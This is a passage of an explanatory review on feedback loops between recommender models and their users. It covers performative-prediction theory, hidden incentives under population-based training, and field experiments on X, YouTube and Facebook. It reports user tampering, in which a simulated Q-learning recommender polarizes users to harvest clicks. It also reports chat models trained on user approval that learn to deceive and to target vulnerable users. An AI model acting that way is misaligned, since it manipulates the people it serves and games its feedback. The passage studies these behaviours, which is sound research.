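| After 50 rounds | 19.9 | 2,328 | 10.0 |
| Long run | 20, or $2f^*$ | No limit | 10, or $f^*$ |

The last loop settles exactly at $f^*$ only because of the numbers chosen. With $\delta = 1$, it would settle at $0.22f^*$. The penalty also makes the model underestimate watch time. When it predicts 10 minutes, people watch for 13. Hardt claims that the loop recovers the relative sizes of the signal across items, which is enough to rank them.

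The loop can even correct bad initial predictions. Suppose a good video with $f^* = 10$ starts with a prediction of 0, and a mediocre one with $f^* = 5$ starts at 20 after an early burst of attention. With $\beta = 1.1$ and $\delta = 0.3$, the good video overtakes the mediocre one in the tenth round. Without the penalty, it never does, and the gap keeps growing.

Hardt proves a similar result for clicks and cross-entropy loss. If a click's log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, are the sum of a stable signal and $\beta$ times the model's predicted log-odds, retraining follows the same kind of equation. When the log-odds diverge, the click probability approaches 0 or 1.

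A platform that cares only about ranking can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of using a penalty. The predictions' relative sizes then approach the signal's under any positive feedback strength, unless the predictions start exactly opposite to the signal. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1.1$, predictions that start unrelated to the signal, at an angle of 90° to it, come within about 4° of it in 20 rounds. With $\beta = 10$, the same improvement is guaranteed within about 170 rounds.

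### Measuring the feedback from two rounds

In Hardt's model, two rounds of retraining are enough to reveal the strength of the feedback. The signal is the same in both rounds, so it cancels out when we compare successive changes:

$$f_{t+2}-f_{t+1} = \frac{\beta}{1+\delta}\,(f_{t+1}-f_t).$$

In the last column of the table, the first three predictions, including the starting value, are 0, 1.538 and 2.840. The second change is 0.846 times the first, and multiplying this ratio by $1+\delta = 1.3$ gives $\beta = 1.1$. The signal's contribution is then $\alpha f^* = 1.3 \times 1.538 - 1.1 \times 0 = 2$ minutes. Engineers can calculate both values without waiting for the loop to settle.

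Hardt suggests using these values to jump straight to $\alpha f^*/(1-\beta)$, the stable model for the loss without the penalty. This makes sense only if $\beta$ is below 1. With $\beta = 1.1$, the stable model is $-2f^*$, which predicts negative watch times and ranks the best video last.

The calculation also fails if the environment drifts. In the gardening log with two possible histories, the predictions changed by 20, 4 and 0.8 points, so the ratio of successive changes gives a feedback strength of 0.2. But if spring caused the increases, the true strength is zero. Hardt shows that under drift, each change in the predictions includes changes in both the signal and the feedback strength, and the ratio can't separate the two.

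The loop can still converge under drift. If the feedback stays below $1+\delta$ by a fixed margin, two different starting models eventually lead to the same predictions. If conditions also repeat every year, the predictions settle into a yearly cycle.

### When the loop settles on a bad ranking

The loop is sure to recover the right ranking only if feedback is equally strong for every item. When the feedback strength $\beta(x)$ varies, Hardt finds that the prediction for $x$ settles at $s(x)/(1+\delta-\beta(x))$, where $s(x)$ is the signal's contribution and $\delta$ is the penalty, so predictions may no longer be proportional to the signal. Suppose a documentary has $s = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, while a prank video has $s = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0.9$ because people readily watch it whenever it appears. With $\delta = 0.3$, the documentary's prediction settles at 2.5 and the prank video's at 3.75.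 Raising the penalty to $\delta = 3$ would rank the documentary first, at 0.57 against 0.48.

Hardt's basic model also assumes that watch time rises in proportion to the prediction, but people using a feed respond to where a video appears. Suppose people would watch the documentary for two minutes and the prank for one, and appearing at the top adds five minutes. If the prank starts on top, people watch it for six minutes and the documentary for two, so retraining keeps the prank on top. The penalty doesn't help because it divides both predictions by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged.

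Hardt's population results also assume that averages are exact and that every kind of user and item stays in the data. They therefore don't cover a new item that gets no clicks in its first ten showings and then disappears from the feed.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the stable signal is only the part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect. That part may reflect quality, but it may also reflect a bias, such as viewers' tendency to skip videos whose presenters have a foreign accent. Suppose this prejudice alone reduces average watch time by 0.2 minutes. With $\beta = 0.9$ and no penalty, the difference settles at 2 minutes, because shorter watch times lower the predictions and lower predictions shorten watch times further. With $\delta = 0.3$, the penalty weakens this amplification and the difference settles at 0.65 minutes, but the bias remains.

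Convergence to a stable model also doesn't show that users benefit. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and performatively optimal models lie within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L_z$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. But the optimal model may have a low loss because it makes users more predictable, as in the coin example.

### Populations with memory

The convergence theorem and Hardt's basic model assume that users respond only to the current model. In the version by Brown and colleagues, the data also depend on the previous period's data:

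$$d_t = \mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t).$$

They assume that a change in the model or in the earlier data moves the new data by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ again standing for smoothness and strong convexity, retraining converges if

$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1.$$

This lowers the limit on $\varepsilon$ from $\gamma/\beta$ to $\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)$. Brown and colleagues show why with an example much like the video one. Suppose people watch for one minute, plus $\varepsilon$ times the prediction, plus $\varepsilon$ times the previous period's average. Retraining sets the prediction equal to that average, so past viewing counts twice, once through habit and once through the model:

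$$d_{t+1} = 1 + 2\varepsilon d_t.$$

Memory lowers the limit on $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.5. When $\varepsilon = 0.6$, watch time settles at 2.5 minutes without memory but keeps growing with it. When $\varepsilon = 0.4$, it settles at 1.67 minutes without memory and 5 minutes with it.

Memory also makes short tests misleading. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, raising the prediction by one minute and keeping it there adds 0.4 minutes of viewing in the first period but 0.67 in the long run. A test that covered only the first period would miss two fifths of the long-run effect.

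Some kinds of memory slow the loop without lowering the limit. Brown and colleagues also consider groups that respond to a new model one or more rounds late, and prove that the original limit of $\gamma/\beta$ still applies. In their simulation of three groups of loan applicants, the fastest group to respond got 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. Retraining only every third round, so that all groups could catch up, reduced this slightly, to 2.09%. The groups' rates eventually became equal, but only after the fastest group had benefited from responding earlier.

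All these results assume that the influence of the past fades: if the platform kept one model in place, its users would end up the same whatever earlier models had shown them. The results therefore don't cover people who permanently acquire a taste from an old feed, or who leave and never return. Brown and colleagues describe their guarantees as "conditional statements" because there is no clear way to check how sensitive a real population is.

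### Why interests can run away while the model settles

Jiang and colleagues found that users' interests can become extreme, whereas the theorems above give conditions under which retraining settles. The results differ mainly because Jiang and colleagues assume that each showing pushes interest further from its resting level, while the theorems assume that feedback is weak or that the platform can weaken it. The equations are similar. Jiang's linear rule multiplies the distance from the resting level by $1+k$ at each showing, and Hardt's multiplies it by $\beta/(1+\delta)$ in each round. Both processes settle if the factor is between −1 and 1. Jiang and colleagues note in an appendix that interests don't degenerate if each step brings different starting levels closer together.

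A platform can choose the penalty $\delta$ but not $k$, which describes how users react. In Jiang's simulation, a penalty that divides every score by the same number would leave the same five items on top, so interests would drift just as fast. Jiang's users also carry every change in interest forward, while in Perdomo's theorem the response depends only on the current model, and in Brown's theorem the effects of earlier models fade.

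The two kinds of result also measure different things. If a user's interest in gardening rises from 5 to 10 on Jiang's scale, the chance of a click rises only from 99.3% to 99.995%. The click predictor hardly changes, so the loop would look settled to engineers even though the user's interest has doubled and is still growing.

The convergence theorems also describe the data as a whole, not individual users. If 100 people become absorbed in gardening while 100 similar people lose interest in it, the overall distribution can stay the same, and so can the model that fits it best.

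## When a system gains an incentive to change its users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm built to maximize clicks learns to change its users as well as to find items they already like, because more predictable users are easier to supply with items they will click. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so such an algorithm would push people towards extremes. He says this has already happened on social media, with grave consequences for democracy.

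Predictable users can bring a platform more clicks. Someone who clicks half of all left-wing posts and half of all right-wing posts gives it a 50% click rate at best. If they instead clicked 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, their average across both kinds would still be 50%, but the platform could get a 90% click rate by showing them only the kind they prefer. This benefit doesn't explain how training would produce a system that makes users more predictable.

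A retrained click predictor has no obvious way to gain an incentive to change its users, because engineers judge every candidate model by clicks already in the log. In the coin example, retraining therefore settled on the stable model rather than the optimal one, which would have moved users further. The stable model moved users too, but training didn't select it for that effect. The same is true of a feed that ranks items by their chance of an immediate click.

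Russell's claim therefore holds only if training compares models, or actions, by what happens after users have responded to them. Reinforcement learning can do this, since it trains a system on rewards that may arrive many steps after an action. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) read Russell's claim as a warning about recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike found that a less obvious process can have the same result.

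### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve a learner's performance, such as its accuracy or reward. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

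Suppose a news site's recommender finds some readers harder to predict than others. Driving those readers away would make it more accurate, so it has an incentive to do so. That incentive stays hidden if training ignores how recommendations affect who comes back. A different training method might reveal it, but the recommender might still not act on it, perhaps because it has too little data to predict which stories drive people away.

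Hiding an incentive to change people is also different from rewarding a system for keeping them the same. A recommender can still change its users by accident when the incentive is hidden, whereas one rewarded for keeping their tastes fixed could suppress changes they would welcome, such as a change of mind after a good argument.

When a complex system doesn't pursue an incentive, it is hard to tell whether the incentive is hidden from the learner or the learner failed to exploit it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", problems so simple that any learner should pursue the incentive if it is revealed.

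### A test with two random numbers

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two numbers at each step:

$$y_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, s\,\sigma^2), \qquad y_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, 1).$$

Both vary around zero, and $s$ is a state that the learner doesn't observe. If its prediction of $y_2$ exceeds 0.5, then $s = 0$ at the next step and $y_1$ will be exactly zero. Otherwise $s = 1$ and $y_1$ varies as usual. The loss is the squared error. (The paper's introduction describes the test with the two numbers swapped.)

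The best predictions for the current step are zero for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, they give an expected total squared error of 2 at every step. A learner that always predicted just over 0.5 for $y_2$ would increase the error on that number from 1 to 1.25 but remove the error on $y_1$, for a total of 1.25, so there is an incentive to influence the data. Ordinary gradient training doesn't act on this incentive, because the gradient of the current loss always moves the prediction of $y_2$ back toward zero and doesn't include the saving on $y_1$, which comes one step later.

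Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method for tuning many learners at once. Each learner trains in its own copy of the problem. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the method copies the fitted parameters and settings of the best 20% of learners over those of the worst 20%, and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's ordinary training is the inner loop, and the copying is the outer loop.

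The learners passed the test without the outer loop but often failed with it, especially when the population was large and the interval was short. Random variation in the data can raise one learner's prediction of $y_2$ above 0.5. Its next $y_1$ is then zero, so its loss tends to be low and the outer loop copies it. The loss function has not changed, but the outer loop compares learners after each has affected its own data.

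The same thing could happen in the coin example if a platform ran many copies of the model, each on its own users. A copy at $\theta = 0.26$ would have slightly more predictable users, so its loss after deployment would be 0.1866, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model at 0.25, and selection would favour it. But one round of ordinary retraining would bring $\theta$ back to 0.252, so selection would have to act often to keep raising it.

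### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The other unit test is a game in which an agent cooperates or defects in each round. Its reward depends on its present action and on what it did in the previous round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. In a recommender, cooperating would correspond to giving up a likely click today to make the user click more tomorrow. Despite the names, the designers want the agent to defect.

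Reinforcement learning multiplies a reward that comes $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ usually lies between 0 and 1. Cooperating yields more total discounted reward than defecting if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero, which should produce a myopic learner that always defects.

Agents trained with a simple reinforcement learning method passed the test, but when population-based training tuned the same agents, many learned to cooperate. This happened even when the interval was one step, so the outer loop scored each agent on a single reward.

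Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round, the original defector earns −0.5, but the copy earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had cooperated. One round later, both earn −0.5. Under the method's rules, copies of the remaining cooperators then replace them. An agent's present reward partly depends on its past actions, so scoring only the present doesn't remove the advantage of having cooperated.

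To separate this correlation from the effect of a longer time horizon, they tried two other methods. An outer loop that maximized total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action and usually picks the highest, sometimes produced cooperation without an outer loop. In three of the five runs shown in the main text, agents with a discount factor of zero cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

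If both previous actions were equally common, the Q-learning agent would estimate the value of defection at 0 and of cooperation at −0.5. But it acts randomly only 10% of the time and otherwise picks the action with the higher estimate, so it usually repeats its previous action. It therefore mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. The two estimates can stay close for a long time, and cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

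The Q-learning result is weaker than the three-out-of-five figure suggests. Across all 30 runs, 10 agents failed. Krueger and colleagues also had to give each agent an unusual start, with cooperation as its previous action and one invented memory of an unrewarding defection. Without this start, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that Q-learning commonly fails this way.

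### Swapping the learners around

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that learner $i$ is in copy $(i+t) \bmod N$ at step $t$, where $N$ is the number of learners. If a learner lowers its own score to improve its environment, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. The outer loop is then less likely to copy the first learner, because its score has fallen relative to its successor's.

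In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. In all 30 runs, it also stopped Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with an interval of one step, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative.

They also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article the user will click, and that article goes at the top. This increases that user type's interest in that type of article. The user type also becomes more or less common among visitors, depending on how much it likes the article. Both effects are built into the simulation, and they tested whether an outer loop would increase them.

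The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training. In population-based training, an outer loop replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster with this training, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. With or without it, the user base typically shrank to a single type after a few hundred steps.

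A better predictor might cause more drift simply because it finds users' favourites sooner, as in Jiang's simulation, so Krueger and colleagues also compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Drift was lower with the outer loop than with ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and higher when it was above 60%. They conclude that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

The results of context swapping cast some doubt on this explanation. Swapping should have removed any advantage a system gained by changing its own users, but it had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the drift. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the 20 user populations become so different that the best predictions for one are wrong for another. This is plausible, but it leaves the news experiment without a successful control. The extra drift might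 come from selection for influence on users, or from some other effect that copying whole networks has on learning.

The result also depends on the settings, and held when the user types started out about equally common and the user base changed faster than users' interests did. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that the learners were small networks tuned by population-based training, a setup quite unlike the deep reinforcement learning in recent recommenders.

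### Outer loops in ordinary engineering

Engineers can create an outer loop without calling it one. Suppose a platform tests two settings of its recommender, A and B, for four weeks and keeps each user on the same setting throughout. Setting B concentrates each user's feed on a few topics, and users become more interested in those topics.

| Click-through rate | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Average |
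|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Setting B | 9.5% | 10% | 10.5% | 11% | 10.25% |

Setting A does better in a one-week test, but B does better over four weeks. If the platform chooses B, it has selected a setting because of its effect on users, even though each model still trains only on past clicks and nobody intended to change users. The results would look the same if B had helped people discover posts they already had reason to like.

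Tuning a model on a held-out log doesn't create this kind of selection, because every candidate is scored on the same past clicks. Live tests can create it if they last long enough for users to respond and the winning version becomes the starting point for the next test. Reassigning users at random every day would work somewhat like context swapping, since both versions would benefit from any change in users.

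The unit tests suggest that ordinary live testing selects for changes in users, but this is an inference. Krueger and colleagues didn't test it, and a platform's engagement figures can't confirm it. But companies use live tests to optimize long-run results. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation* (2025) models a series of product launches as stochastic gradient descent, in which each launch is a noisy step towards or away from the best value of a long-term metric. In this model, the process takes twice as long to converge if launches must pass a one-sided test at the 5% level rather than the 40% level. If part of a metric's response comes from changes in users, these steps will also favor the changes in users that raise the metric. In the language of performative prediction, a long live test measures the fit and shift terms together.

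YouTube has automated such a process. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe language models from Google's Gemini family that propose changes to YouTube's recommender, write the code and manage the tests. They state the task as two nested problems:

$$\theta^*(\Phi) = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\mathcal{D};\theta,\Phi), \qquad \Phi^* = \arg\max_\Phi \mathcal{M}(\theta^*(\Phi)).$$

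The inner problem fits the ranking model's parameters $\theta$ to logged data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer problem searches for the configuration $\Phi$ that gives the best live results $\mathcal{M}$ within limits such as training cost. $\Phi$ includes the network's design and the definition of its reward. One agent proposes configurations and scores them offline. Another decides once a day which to test on live users and which tests to stop. A shared journal records the results, which guide later proposals. Because user satisfaction shows up only in delayed and noisy behaviour, feedback takes days or weeks. Several changes found this way have gone into production.

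This setup has an inner and an outer loop, but it probably selects less strongly for influence than population-based training does. The outer loop carries forward configurations rather than fitted parameters, and Krueger and colleagues list copying parameters as one reason their method has so much control over the outcome. Live trials are also far slower than simulated ones. *RecHarness* (2026), which surveys several similar systems, notes that each edit requires a costly and noisy trial and that many edits fail. But YouTube's agents can rewrite the reward, which may affect what the recommender learns more than changing the learning rate would.

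### Recommenders trained for later rewards

A long-horizon recommender doesn't need an outer loop to reveal the incentive. Its designers train it, usually by reinforcement learning, to maximize a discounted sum of future rewards,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big],$$

where $r_t$ might be 1 for a click at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Clicks that a recommendation makes possible later now count in its favour. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Russell, conclude in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that long-horizon training gives a system direct incentives to manipulate its users.

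The strength of the incentive depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose an unwelcome item lowers the chance of a click now by 0.3, but raises the chance at every later step by 0.02. The discounted gain is $0.02\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is 0.18, which is less than the immediate loss. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 1.98, more than six times the loss. The gain and loss are equal at about $\gamma = 0.94$.

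Training also has to detect such a small effect. A randomized comparison needs about 9,500 users per group to distinguish a 42% click rate from a 40% one, which is easy for a large platform. Tracing a click in June to one of the thousands of items shown since April is much harder, especially when showing people what they already like brings more clicks immediately. An incentive can therefore exist for years without any system acting on it.

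Kasirzadeh and Evans call the pursuit of this incentive "user tampering". In their causal diagram, a recommendation affects a user's hidden opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can raise its expected reward by influencing the user's opinions. A system "exploits" it if, in some situation, it learns to make a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

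The second definition also covers recommenders that only adapt to changes in their users. Suppose right-wing posts make a left-leaning user more left-wing. A myopic recommender trained on such users may learn to show left-wing posts where it would have shown centrist ones if opinions had stayed fixed. Its recommendations differ between the two worlds, but only because it has adapted to the change. A better test of whether the reward for later clicks caused a difference would compare a recommender that gets this reward with a myopic one trained in the same world.

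Kasirzadeh and Evans demonstrated tampering in a simulation where a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Five kinds of user have different chances of clicking posts from each source. Seeing posts from the opposing side gradually makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization, but they don't claim it models the process realistically.

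The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking left-wing posts and a 10% chance of clicking each other kind. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks on average if the user's opinions didn't change. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise the 40% to the limit of 75%, showing those first and then 20 left-wing posts would bring $10 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.75 = 16$ clicks on average.

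Q-learning found a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which helped identify the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, despite their low click rate, and in the second half it switched to left-wing ones. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It mostly showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with new users not seen in training.

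A much cruder recommender earned similar rewards. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts, then stuck with whichever had the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, since training kept converging on tampering even though other strategies did about as well. But if users' opinions had stayed fixed, the crude recommender could have averaged at most 10 clicks from the strongly left-wing user, with two from the random posts and eight from the rest. Some of its reward therefore probably came from polarizing users by chance. The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to tamper deliberately, but not that doing so earns much more reward than tampering by accident.

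They also argue that most remedies for reward tampering, in which a system alters its own reward function, won't transfer. Here the reward function still counts clicks in the same way, but the recommender changes the user who clicks. Several of the remedies assume that the hidden quantity being protected doesn't affect what the system observes next. But a user's opinions do affect their next click, and a recommender that couldn't learn from clicks would be useless. It might work to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user, but that model would go out of date if the user became interested in politics independently of the recommender.

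### Influence, manipulation and evidence

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the words preference, opinion, belief and interest interchangeably, and their simulation reduces all four to a chance of clicking. This makes it hard to separate tampering from ordinary influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticizes other work for equating manipulation with any significant change in preference. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that people often consent to such changes. For example, someone who asks a music service for an introduction to jazz wants it to change what they enjoy.

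Real recommenders may not act on this incentive. In a talk, *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems*, Carroll (2023) noted that many recommenders now optimize long-term engagement, then asked whether recommendations are powerful enough to manipulate people and whether real systems would act on the incentive to do so. Outsiders can rarely check, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, because nearly all popular platforms keep their algorithms secret and a harmful change in users is hard to establish. Kasirzadeh and Evans also acknowledge that their simulation provides little evidence about how tampering would appear in practice. They call for tests with more varied content, longer sessions, users who also change for outside reasons, and deep Q-learning, which large platforms are more likely to use.

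### Deployed systems with longer horizons

YouTube's ranking model is one deployed example. Wang and colleagues say it estimates the long-term value of each possible ranking, using a reward built from users' interactions within a session.

*RecoMind* (2025) compares a recommender trained by reinforcement learning with a greedy one that considers only the next step, in a live test with 40 million users of a video platform. The reinforcement-learning recommender increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. Looking ahead may have helped because early videos affected users' mood or revealed what they wanted that day. But the training counted only rewards within one session. It could reward a video for keeping someone watching tonight, but not for changing their taste in a way that increased viewing only next month, so any lasting effect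 on taste would be a by-product.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a recommender that optimizes the value of a user's continuing relationship with a creator. In a test on the short-video app Kuaishou in late 2024, with 20% of users in the treatment group, the recommender raised average watch time by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Kwai's live-streaming feed used the same method to optimize revenue.

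*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users per group. Adding predictions of whether users would return to saved posts raised clicks on revisited posts by 0.95–1.42%, with a larger gain over seven days than on the same day. A model trained by ordinary supervised learning to predict these returns can still make a recommender optimize for behaviour further in the future. If the feed ranks posts partly by the chance that a user will come back within a week, it favours posts that bring people back, whether by being useful or by building a habit.

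*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes another Pinterest system, which rewards a recommendation for the activity that follows it. Tests on 1.5% of home feed traffic lasted three to four weeks and found statistically significant gains in engagement. One measure, "successful sessions", correlates with how many days people use the site. All these live tests measured behaviour, so they don't show whether anyone's tastes changed.

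### Chat assistants trained on approval

A similar incentive can arise when developers train a chat assistant on user approval, such as thumbs-up clicks. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in average results. A chat assistant also has more ways to influence people than a recommender does, because it writes its own messages instead of choosing from existing items. However, these experiments show models gaming feedback rather than shifting preferences, since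 a model can win approval by deceiving someone once without lastingly changing what that person wants.

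## What experiments on real platforms show

Theorems and simulations rely on assumptions about how people respond to a feed. Experiments with real users can check those assumptions, but most test only one step of the feedback loop: whether the ranking changes what people see, whether exposure changes what they do, whether it changes what they think or want, or whether changed behaviour changes the next model. A feedback loop exists only if the ranking changes behaviour and that change in turn affects the ranking. Much of this research concerns politics, because critics fear that feeds polarize people, so it covers opinions better than tastes in music or gardening.

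### What the ranking puts on the screen

Researchers can test the effect on exposure by comparing two feeds for the same user at the same moment. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-ranked feed would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets.

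The engagement-ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations (SD, a measure of the spread in ratings). They were also angrier, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in the summer of 2023, when Twitter was becoming X. They recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds, about 268,500 posts from each type of feed. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological one. News organizations supplied 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27.3% and 21.5%, respectively. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by 2.9 percentage points and that of liberal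 posts by 1.0.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 US users in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They compared the values that posts expressed with how strongly the ranking amplified those posts, and traced the mismatch between the amplified values and users' stated values to tensions in what people engage with.

A ranking can change what people see without leading them to ever more extreme material. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) analysed transcripts of videos that YouTube recommended and found that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones. The data came from YouTube's API and didn't reflect anyone's viewing history, so the analysis could have missed escalation that depends on personalization. A study cited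 in the paper used automated accounts and found that videos became more extreme along a chain of recommendations, but only slightly.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) ran bots that first copied the histories of real YouTube users. According to Liu and colleagues, the recommendations quickly stopped reflecting an extremist history once a bot switched to moderate videos. This suggests that YouTube's recommender weighted recent behaviour heavily, so users could leave a narrow feed by changing what they watched. The experiment doesn't show whether real users would do so.

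The comparisons on X may understate the algorithm's influence. A chronological feed shows posts from accounts a person follows, and Milli and colleagues point out that people choose those accounts partly based on what the algorithm showed them earlier.

### What people do in response

Liu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube and invited people to watch up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next one from four recommendations. These were either "balanced", with two videos on each side of the issue, or "slanted", with three on the same side as the last video and one on the other. The three experiments of this kind recruited 7,851 people in the United States, who watched for an average of 23 minutes.

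The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. But someone picking at random would also have watched more videos from the side they started on. With three of four recommendations on the same side as the current video, a random picker's chance of being on the starting side is 75% at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. The average is about 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced version, so random picking would also produce a difference of about 12 points.

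Under both versions, the share of videos that liberals and conservatives watched from their own side was 4 to 5 percentage points higher than random choice would predict. But the slant changed what they watched by no more than it changed what they were offered. A log from this site would contain more clicks on one side even if nobody had become more inclined to choose that side.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment that reduced how much participants saw from politically like-minded sources. Their total engagement with these sources fell, but they engaged with a larger share of the like-minded posts they did see. This is why the number of clicks and the click rate need separate treatment. Time spent on Facebook didn't change significantly (−0.02 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.050 to 0.004).

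The higher rate could mean that people valued like-minded posts more when there were fewer of them, or that the remaining posts were a better match. Either way, a click predictor retrained on these data might raise its estimates for like-minded posts, leading the platform to show more of them again. This feedback loop would counteract the reduction in like-minded posts instead of amplifying it, although the experiment didn't test what a retrained model would do.

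In the main part of their study, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off. About 85% of participants said they mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

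Switching the algorithm on raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD. Switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. People whose algorithm was switched on also became more likely to follow at least one conservative account (11.7%, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed). These percentages are based on fewer than 300 people in each group, so the difference amounts to about ten people.

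*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 participants during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

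The extension had no statistically significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and reshared posts. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), suggests that any effect on engagement would be small, but its figures don't fully support this. Participants who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group. A difference that large would matter to a platform, but the experiment was too small to show whether it was real.

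People may also engage with posts they would rather not see. Milli and colleagues asked participants to rate tweets by whether they wanted to be shown more like them. Participants rated engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 SD higher overall than chronological ones, and they rated engagement-ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than chronological political tweets. But Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed. A model trained on engagement would therefore receive positive feedback for some posts its users didn't want.

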